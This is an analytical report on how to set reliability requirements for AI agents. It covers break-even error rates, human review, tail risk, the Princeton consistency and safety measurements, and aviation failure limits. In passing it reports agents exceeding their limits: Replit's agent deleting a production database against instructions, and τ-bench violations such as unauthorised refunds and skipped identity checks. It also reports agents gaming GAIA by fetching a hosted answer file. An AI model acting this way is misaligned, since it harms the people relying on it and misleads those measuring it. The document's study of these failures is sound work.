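# Setting reliability requirements for AI agents from low to high stakes

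## What a reliability requirement is and how stakes change it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions with tools, such as sending a payment or changing a record, rather than only producing text. A reliability requirement is a stated limit on how often or how badly an agent may fail, which the agent must meet before an organisation lets it operate. Engineers have long set such limits for aircraft parts and industrial equipment. The practice is new for agents, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what the limit should apply to.

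Suppose an online shop has an agent handle customer refunds. The agent reads the request, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, decides on an amount and issues the payment. Each action is a step, and the whole sequence from request to payment or refusal is a task. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for refund approval, among other uses, because it requires judgment about exceptions and context that fixed rules handle badly.

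### Failures, units and severity

Someone has to define failures before anyone can count them. A wrong amount clearly counts as a failure, and a right amount probably should too if the agent opened another customer's records to reach it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They count an unauthorised action as a failure, but count it as a success when an agent recognises an unclear case and passes it to a person.

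The error rate is the share of attempts that fail, and it is hard to interpret unless the unit is specified. For an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day, an error rate of 1% per task means 100 failures a day. An error rate of 1% per step can mean a higher rate per task, since one bad step can spoil the whole task. For repeated attempts, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two common scores, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed). If an agent gets a given refund right 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@3 is 99.9% and its pass^3 is 73%. Pass@3 is of little use to a shop that pays out on the first attempt, because it counts a refund as a success even if only a later attempt is right.

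Counting failed cases may also be the wrong measure. If the shop's 100 daily failures all fall on $20 refunds, it has mishandled $2,000, but if they all fall on $5,000 refunds, it has mishandled $500,000 at the same error rate per task. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), in which human caseworkers handle benefits that help low-income US households buy food, measures errors in dollars. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the federal rules, which contain all the parts of a reliability requirement: a unit, a tolerance, a limit and a penalty. The official error rate is the dollars overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits issued, and errors below a tolerance ($56 in fiscal 2024) do not count. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefit bill itself, starting at 5% of it.

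Very high success rates are described in "nines". Three nines is 99.9% and five nines is 99.999%. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that the two look alike on a chart, but over a million cases three nines means 1,000 failures and five nines means 10.

Severity is how much harm a failure does once it has happened. Stakes are the harm that a failure in a given use could cause, including whether anyone can undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats the harm and whether it can be undone as separate properties of a task, called criticality and reversibility. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it, executing a trade or deleting a database is not. A reliability requirement therefore applies to a use rather than a model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) illustrates this with a "failure budget", a maximum number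 of weighted failures per 1,000 requests. A credit-decision system and an internal search assistant may run on the same model and still need very different budgets.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as "probability and consequence" and object to the usual practice of multiplying the two. For them, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage. One refund error in 100 that costs $20 and one in a million that costs $200,000 both average 20 cents a case, but a shop would regard them as different problems. Ranking the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst one downwards gives a curve that shows the chance of losing at least any given amount. The far end of that curve shows tail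 risk, which is the risk of rare failures with very large harm that an average can hide.

### The break-even error rate

Multiplication is still the natural place to start, because it gives a limit in one line. Let a correct refund be worth b to the shop, after the cost of running the agent, and let a failure cost h. With an error rate of e per task, the average gain per task is (1 − e)b − eh. The gain is positive when

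e < b / (b + h).

If a success is worth b = $5 and a failure costs h = $20, the agent pays for itself at any error rate below 20%. For the same agent and the same b, raising h to $5,000 lowers the limit to about 0.1%, or three nines, and raising h to $5 million lowers it to about one in a million.

Medicine has used the same reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing "the patient is sick" with "the agent is right" gives the break-even formula, stated as a minimum success rate. The paper has two thresholds because a doctor can also order a test first. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold,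 test between the two, and treat above the higher one. An organisation using an agent has similar options, with human review in place of the test.

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) note that clinicians have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds often looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They add that the classic formula assumes that probabilities and outcomes are independent, and that the threshold changes with how much weight a patient gives to harm. Both points apply to the agent. If it errs more often on large or unusual refunds, an average e and an average h will understate the loss. The value of h also depends on whose losses it includes, since a wrongly refused refund may cost the shop almost nothing but cost the customer a month's rent.

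### Comparison with a human worker

The break-even rate answers whether the agent is better than leaving the task undone. Usually somebody has to do the task, and the alternative is a person who also makes mistakes. Suppose the human error rate is e_H and the agent saves an amount s per task. From here on let h stand for the whole difference between a task done right and a task done wrong (strictly b + h in the earlier notation, though at high stakes b hardly matters). The agent's extra failures cost (e − e_H)h per task, so the agent is preferable when

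e < e_H + s / h.

With a saving of $8 and a human error rate of 2%, the limit at h = $100 is 2% + 8%, or 10%. The shop can accept an agent that fails five times as often as its staff, because the saving covers the cost of the extra failures. At h = $10,000, the limit is 2% + 0.08%, or 2.08%. As stakes rise, the saving adds less to the limit, which approaches the human error rate.

The human comparison is a much looser standard than break-even, and it can mislead. At h = $10,000 and b = $5, the break-even error rate is about 0.05%, so a human worker with an error rate of 2% misses it by a factor of 40 and loses about $200 per task on average. An agent with an error rate of 2.05% would be slightly cheaper but would still lose about as much. The human comparison makes sense where the task has to happen regardless, or where its true value is far above $5. Otherwise, it may be better for nobody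 to do the task in its present form.

It also requires measuring the human error rate, which is expensive. For SNAP, as Chohlas-Wood describes, state administrators draw a random sample of households every month, and state auditors re-examine the files and interview the recipients again.

### What human review changes

Suppose now that a reviewer looks at every refund before the money leaves, at a cost of v per task, and catches a share r of the agent's errors. Only e(1 − r) of the refunds go out wrong. If corrections are free and always right, deployment pays when

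e < (b − v) / ((1 − r)(b + h)).

With b = $5 and h = $5,000, a review that costs $1 and has a catch rate of 80% raises the limit from about 0.1% to about 0.4%. If the review costs $5, it cancels out the whole benefit, and no agent is reliable enough to be worth using.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops the assumption that a detected error is always corrected. In its model, a worker who detects an AI error redoes the task, which takes as much effort as doing it by hand from the start, and may also fail. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the reviewer catches 80% of its errors and the human redo succeeds 98% of the time, about 1.1% of tasks still end in error. Workers in the model also choose how much effort to put into checking. A worker who bears less of the loss than the institution does may rationally check less than the institution needs,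 and a small difference in checking ability can determine whether a worker reviews carefully or not at all.

Review also has a break-even point, the defect rate above which it saves more time than it takes. In an experiment with AI reviewers, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) assigned 3 minutes to each lookup and 10 hours to each error that escaped review. A full check of a draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so checking every draft in full saved time only when more than 4.5% of drafts were defective (27 minutes out of 600). Checks with fewer lookups missed more of the planted defects. One lookup found 32% of them, three found 48% and nine found all of them.

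The calculation depends on r, the share of agent errors that reviewers catch, which is its least certain number. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians went back over 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya and found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final documentation, so by that count the clinicians stopped about 42%. Leaving aside the cost of review, a 42% catch rate allows an agent error rate 1.7 times as high as no review would, while an 80% catch rate would allow one five times as high.

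Catch rates can be lower still. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated and was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, so the exact figures will not transfer to a clinic, but the direction of the effect is hard to dismiss. Reviewers may also not notice that they are missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, participants tested the agent's code and looked at its results, but they did not gather the particular evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed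 flat across tasks while their detection rates varied substantially.

Reviewing only some cases takes less work, but it requires a way to identify the cases that need review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases, using a rule to decide which verdicts went to a clinician. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For agent and reviewer together to reach a target accuracy of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. A requirement based only on the agent's accuracy would not reflect this difference in review workload.

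Pointing the reviewer to the specific error may help even more. Chohlas-Wood simulated reviews of SNAP cases before payment, assuming that a ten-minute search of one part of a file corrects its errors half the time and that a five-minute check of an AI flag corrects a real error 80% of the time. Under the main assumptions, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. Nobody has yet shown that a language model can flag errors in real case files as well as the simulation assumes, and no flag would reveal a job that the applicant never mentioned.

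### When one failure is ruinous or irreversible

Every limit so far is based on expected loss, the average loss over many tasks. That is reasonable when failures are small and frequent enough to average out, but not when a single failure can end the series of tasks.

Suppose the refund agent can draw on the shop's main account, and that once in a million tasks it makes an error that costs $4 million. At b = $5 the break-even rate is 1.25 in a million, so the agent meets the break-even requirement and makes money on average. But the shop has only $1 million in reserve. It earns $50,000 a day from 10,000 refunds, so it needs 60 days to save the other $3 million. There is about a 45% chance that the error happens within those 60 days and bankrupts the shop.

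The average error rate also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or many at once. One hundred failures every day give the same error rate per task as 10,000 failures on one day in a hundred. A person who misreads the refund policy gets only their own cases wrong, but an agent that misreads it after a software update may get every case wrong until somebody notices.

Pan and colleagues offer the product of violation probability and average severity as a simple measure of risk, but warn that severity in agents is often heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. One remedy is to set a second limit alongside the average. Chatrath and colleagues' method allows for one, either as a cap on the probability of a bad outcome or as a limit on Conditional Value at Risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. For the shop, the rule might be that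 the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year must stay below one in 10,000, however profitable the agent is on average.

The other remedy is to reduce h. If the payment tool refuses any refund above $200, the $4 million scenario can no longer happen by that route, even though the agent is no more accurate. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and to require human oversight of actions like large refunds until confidence in the agent has grown. The timing of oversight matters because an audit a week later can recover a mistaken store credit but not a deleted database. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, so supervision has to happen while the agent is working.

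### What a clean test record can support

A limit is only useful if someone can show that the agent meets it. Suppose the agent handles n test refunds without a failure. If the tests were independent and the agent's true error rate were p per task, the probability of no failures would be (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is approximately 3/n, and any higher error rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited it to Hanley and recommended it to surgeons who reported operations with no complications. They gave it for n above 30.

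One hundred refunds without an error therefore support only the claim that the error rate is below about 3%. Calls for agents to reach three to five nines imply a great deal of testing, because showing three nines takes about 3,000 error-free trials and showing five nines takes about 300,000. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day would produce 300,000 cases in a month, but someone has to check that each one was right. At five minutes per check, that takes 25,000 hours. If one error occurs, showing three nines takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

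The hardest condition to meet is that the trials be independent. Three thousand variations on the same easy request are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The record also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, and Pan and colleagues want affected parts retested whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes.

Using the upper bound in the break-even formula can mislead. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.1%, which is the break-even rate at h = $5,000, so a cautious manager might reject the agent. But 0.1% is the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the record. An analyst who began by treating every error rate as equally plausible would now expect about 0.03%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later decision calculations, and recommends using the whole range of plausible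 rates, including what earlier experience suggests. The bound suits a regulator who wants proof that a limit holds, but it can badly skew a choice between an agent and a human worker because it penalises whichever has the shorter record.

Targeted testing can reduce the number of trials needed to measure a low error rate. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring an error rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million random trials. They found that the failures of three small language models on templated school mathematics problems clustered around particular inputs. On one template, about 82% of one model's failures came with a single input value, the fraction 2/7. Their method learns where failures cluster, samples those inputs more heavily and corrects for the imbalance afterwards. In the best case it needed 156 times fewer trials than uniform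 sampling. Testers must be able to generate inputs at will and know the right answers, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for a customer's account of a broken kettle. Clustering also means that the measured error rate no longer applies if live requests contain more of the failure-prone inputs than the test did.

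## The Princeton tests of average accuracy and rare, costly failures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Researchers usually give an agent one try at each task and publish one number, its accuracy (the share of tasks it got right). One minus the accuracy is the error rate per task, and an organisation that wants to limit failures might reasonably start with that rate.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that average accuracy leaves out most of what matters in deployment. They describe two file-management agents that are both right 80% of the time. When they fail, one puts files in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes permanently deletes documents from a shared drive. The Princeton group took four questions from aviation, nuclear power and other fields that have long dealt with dangerous failures.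 Does the agent behave the same way each time (consistency)? Does it still work when conditions change (robustness)? Does its stated confidence indicate whether it has succeeded (predictability)? How often does it break rules, and how badly (safety)?

### How the tests worked

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and each has one short correct answer. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent works as a customer service representative, talking to a simulated customer, looking up bookings, and changing or refunding them. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

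τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, and the Princeton group kept the other 26. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on the cleaned set lists the faults, which include answer keys that required cancelling flights the airline's policy said could not be cancelled. The effect on scores is large. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the clean ones. GAIA had a different problem, which was that agents could reach the answers. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for the project, some agents went straight to websites that hosted the answer file. The group blocked those sites and closed two other leaks before producing the final results.

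Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions, for 130 runs on τ-bench and 825 on GAIA. The group set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero for models that had that setting. It then tested the agents with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for broken rules.

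### Consistency, pass@k and pass^k

Let p be the share of runs on one task that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04.

The preprint's formula overstated the variation between runs by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. Any task with both successes and failures therefore got a negative score, which the formula raised to zero, so four successes in five runs counted as no more consistent than three. The corrected formula is also biased as an estimate of consistency in future runs, because it only describes the runs that happened. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because chance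 alone makes some sets of five lopsided.

An agent can also be consistent without being accurate. In Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an early model has an accuracy of 20.5% but an outcome consistency of 0.76, mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks. This consistency has some value, since an organisation can keep the agent away from those tasks. But a minimum consistency score only makes sense alongside a minimum accuracy.

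Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. These measures are easier to turn into a requirement. Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate over 100 tasks. If one always solves the same 60 tasks, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 60%. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, its pass@5 is 99% and its pass^5 is 8%. A manager could give the first agent its 60 tasks and do the rest by hand, but could not safely leave the second agent to do any task alone. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites a similar result from the original τ-bench study, in which agents that succeeded on 60% of single runs could show only 25% consistency over repeated trials.

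Rabanser and colleagues report a gap between pass@k and pass^k without printing the values, but some of them can be worked out. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829 on 26 tasks. The paper describes five runs per task, but these figures appear to come from three, because 62 successes in 78 runs is 79.5% and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. With three runs per task, a consistency of 0.829 means that 5 tasks had mixed results. GPT-5.5 must then have solved 18 or 19 tasks every time and 23 or 24 at least once, so its pass^3 is about 70% and its pass@3 about 90%.

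The same arithmetic applied to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks solved every time. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829 between the two models, but the newer one could be trusted with about six more tasks. The consistency score doesn't reflect most of this improvement because it stays the same when a task goes from always failing to always succeeding. Pass^k is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over.

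Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their token use and cost varied a lot too, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

### Reworded requests and failing tools

The robustness scores are ratios. The group divided an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy and capped the result at 1.

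For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction the way a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments, but kept all the information. Results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88 on GAIA, meaning its accuracy fell from 79% to about 70%. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69. Rewording reduced accuracy less on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

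Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed, and Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical faults but not with a change of wording. The fault test may have been easy. The test software introduced a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it also retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten would remain after all three retries, so the agent would see a failure in roughly 2% of calls. The group says its tests cover only some of the disruptions that agents meet in practice.

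### Confidence as a warning of failure

The paper recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The chatbot's answer gave no sign that it might be wrong. The customer bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, but the airline refused the refund because its actual policy didn't allow it. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages.

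Two measures test whether an agent's confidence carries such a signal. Calibration compares stated confidence with results. The group sorted runs into bins by confidence and took the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. If an agent reports 90% confidence on a set of runs and 70% of them succeed, the gap for that bin is 0.2. The group then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more runs, and subtracted the result from 1. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

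An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If it reports 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which runs failed. Discrimination matters more to an organisation that can review only some cases, because it determines whether reviewers look at the ones most likely to be wrong.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's models were the best calibrated. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, accepting only an agent's most confident runs barely raised accuracy for most models. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were the exceptions, and their advantage was modest.

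The combined predictability score makes recent models look better than this. It is a Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (counting success as 1 and failure as 0). An agent that reported 100% confidence on every run would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a predictability of 0.82 on τ-bench and an accuracy of 81%, so it scored barely higher than it would have by reporting 100% confidence every time. Had it always reported 81%, it would have scored about 0.85. The score rises with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at spotting its own mistakes, although Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy.

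### What changed over two years of models

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The dashboard also shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. These are among the newest models it covers, and it doesn't include the frontier models released since May 2026.

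Princeton University gives these τ-bench scores for six of the models:

| Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
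| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Small differences here mean little. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.5 in accuracy appears to come from two extra successes in 78 runs.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is hard to assess because the two scores start from different levels. Accuracy can start near zero, but a weak agent already gets a high consistency score if it fails steadily and a high robustness score if it fails just as often when conditions change. Claude 3 Haiku failed four tasks in five and still had an overall reliability of 0.70. Overall reliability therefore had much less room to rise than accuracy, and comparing their rates of improvement exaggerates the difference. The findings on individual measures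 are more convincing, particularly the weak discrimination, which is near chance for some of the most accurate models.

For the same reason, the overall score would be a poor reliability requirement. GPT-5.2 would meet a minimum of 0.80 even though it failed 40% of its tasks. The group advises practitioners to look at the individual measures that matter for their use.

### Why safety has a separate score

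Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because they regard violations as "inherently a tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still look good if its safety score were averaged with three others. They propose treating safety as a hard constraint, so that better scores elsewhere cannot offset any fall in it.

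On τ-bench, GPT-4o looked for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong refunds or charges, skipped identity checks and exceptions made under customer pressure, among other violations. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Wrong refunds or charges were the most common violation for every model.

The safety score combines two numbers. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation. Harm is 1 minus the average severity of the runs that did have one, where the worst violation in a run counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. Then

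safety = 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm).

For GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, compliance is 0.936 and harm is 0.400, so safety is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962.

This is still an average, because multiplying the chance of a violation by the mean severity of violations gives the mean severity over all runs, with clean runs counted as zero. The paper attributes the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who objected to reducing risk to such a product. If the agent in the group's own example causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs and does nothing wrong otherwise, its safety score is 0.99, the same as that of an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs.

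The weights make this worse, because the most severe violation can count only four times as much as a minor one. Deleting data gets a weight of 1, while a wrong output that someone can easily correct gets 0.25. In the refund example from the previous section, a failure could cost $20 or $4 million, a ratio of 200,000. The judge, GPT-4o, rates each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 as "high", for problems such as exposed personal data, but the formula gives those scores the medium weight of 0.5.

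GPT-5.5's safety score of 0.962 is an average that can obscure serious failures. If it comes from 78 runs, five of them contained a violation, and the published weights imply that one or two of those five were in the top severity class. An airline would want to read those transcripts first. GPT-5.2 has a slightly higher safety score of 0.968, but the difference is only that four runs contained violations instead of five.

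### Measuring the worst runs

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst 0.1% of runs is the average loss across those runs, where the worst runs are those with the largest losses.

Suppose agent A loses $100 once in 100 runs, and agent B loses $100,000 once in 100,000 runs. Neither loses anything otherwise.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 99.999% |
| Mean loss per run | $1 | $1 |
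| Mean loss in the worst 1% of runs | $100 | $100 |
| Mean loss in the worst 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Mean loss in the worst 0.001% | $100 | $100,000 |

B is much more accurate than A, but their mean losses are the same. B's average loss is higher in the worst 0.1% of runs, which is 100 runs out of 100,000. A loses $100 in each of its worst 100 runs, while B loses $100,000 in one and nothing in the other 99, an average of $1,000 per run.

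The share needs to be smaller than the frequency of ordinary failures, so that these don't obscure the rare ones. At a share of 1% or more, the two agents look identical again, because the worst cases then include every loss either agent makes and CVaR becomes the mean loss divided by the share. An organisation that copied a share of 5% from some other use would miss how agent B differs.

Some work on agents already uses tail measures, such as the optional CVaR limit in Chatrath and colleagues' review method. Pan and colleagues call for benchmarks that report tails and severity instead of means. The main obstacle remains that someone has to assign a loss to each failure, in dollars or some other unit, and the Princeton data contain only three severity classes.

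A test may also miss rare failures entirely. Agent B's loss has less than a 1% chance of occurring even once in 825 runs, so a test as large as the GAIA one would almost certainly record a CVaR of zero. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, a method from reliability engineering in which testers concentrate on the conditions most likely to cause severe failures. For an agent, these might include corrupted memory, misleading content or access to tools it should not use. This can show how an agent could lose $100,000, but not how often it would do so in normal use, unless the testers also know how common those conditions are.

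A cap on losses, like the $200 refund limit in the previous section, doesn't depend on that estimate. A cap of $1,000 per run reduces agent B's mean loss in the worst 0.1% of runs from $1,000 to $10.

### Whether high-stakes agents need three to five nines

In *New Paper*, an essay that accompanied the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that an agent working on its own in a high-stakes setting needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its other reliability problems stop mattering. They did not think agents based on language models were on track to reach that accuracy, but they listed ways they might be wrong.

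One limitation is that the researchers' choice of measures is partly subjective. They fixed the list before running the experiments so that their expectations about the results could not influence it. This guards against picking measures to suit a conclusion, but not against problems in the measures themselves, such as a predictability score that depends on accuracy.

Reliability may also be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Extended in a straight line, the trend in the preprint would have reached 100% reliability in three years. The essay rejects that forecast because it assumes that each tenfold cut in unreliability will take about as much work as the one before, as in going from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. This is a sensible assumption, but it doesn't show that agents are off track, because that depends on how long each step takes. Between GPT-5.2 and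 GPT-5.5, the error rate on τ-bench roughly halved in four and a half months. At that pace it would reach 0.1% in about three years. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell from 28% to 18% in eleven months, and at that pace reaching 0.1% would take about ten years. Neither forecast deserves much weight, since each rests on two models and 26 tasks.

The objection most relevant to reliability requirements is that high enough accuracy makes everything else redundant, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy. Below that, one agent may fail on a known set of tasks, which people can take over, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time.

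They are right about that, and the same reasoning counts against three to five nines as a general standard. By the break-even formula in the previous section, three nines is the right limit when a failure costs about 1,000 times what a success is worth, and five nines when the ratio is about 100,000. Uses that people would call high-stakes span that range and extend beyond it. Accuracy also doesn't measure how severe failures are. Agent B has five nines and could still bankrupt a small firm, while agent A has two and never loses more than $100 at a time.

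People don't usually meet this standard either. The paper gives human accuracy on GAIA as typically above 90%, which is one nine. If an agent would replace a person on a task that has to be done anyway, requiring three nines could mean keeping the person even when the agent is more accurate. Human error tends to be tolerable because someone can often catch or undo it. For this reason, Pan and colleagues add recoverability to the four Princeton dimensions. It covers how quickly people can detect and stop a failure, and whether they can reverse it.

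The case for many nines is strongest when an organisation can't cap the loss, reverse the action or tell which runs are likely to fail. It can then only limit how often the agent fails, and that limit has to be very strict. The group's recommendations partly reflect this. They want requirements to rise with autonomy, so that a coding assistant whose suggestions a person reviews can be less reliable than an agent that acts unattended. Their examples of agents that went wrong include Replit's, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They also propose that organisations report incidents as airlines do, repeat the tests as models and tools change, and set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its test environment, though they don't say what those scores should be.

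Tests on this scale could not confirm three nines even if the agent never failed. By the rule of three, 825 runs without a failure would show only that the error rate is below about 0.4%, and 130 such runs would show only that it is below about 2.3%. Both bounds are too low because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. If the 26 airline tasks count as 26 trials, a perfect record would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 11%, so it would not establish even one nine.

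## Failure rates graded by severity in aircraft and industrial safety

The Princeton group wants organisations to set minimum scores for agents but doesn't specify what they should be. Aviation authorities have published limits on failure rates for decades, with stricter limits for more severe harm. The limits for US airliners appear in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same severity classes and probabilities.

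### How the limit falls as the harm rises

An aircraft maker first lists the "failure conditions", meaning the ways failures could affect the aircraft or the people in and around it. One example is a thrust reverser that opens in flight. The maker then assigns each condition to a severity class, which determines how often the condition may occur.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
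|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

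The limits are order-of-magnitude values. The FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit for hazardous or catastrophic conditions, and it asks for no calculation for minor ones.

In aviation, the allowed failure rate falls by a factor of a million from minor to catastrophic failures. The Princeton safety score, by contrast, counts the worst violation only four times as much as the mildest. Aviation's top class is still coarse, since the same limit applies to a failure that kills two people and one that kills 300.

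The maker calculates the average probability by dividing the number of times it expects the condition to occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type by their total expected flight hours. That average could understate the risk of a failure that matters only during landing, so the FAA wants such a failure to meet the limit within the phase of flight where it can happen. Averaging can understate an agent's risk in the same way. If an agent takes 99 harmless steps for every payment it makes, its rate of wrong payments is 100 times lower per step than per payment.

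### Where one in a billion came from

The figure goes back to Concorde. As the FAA recounts, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of them came from aircraft systems. That left a budget of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airliner had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

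10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

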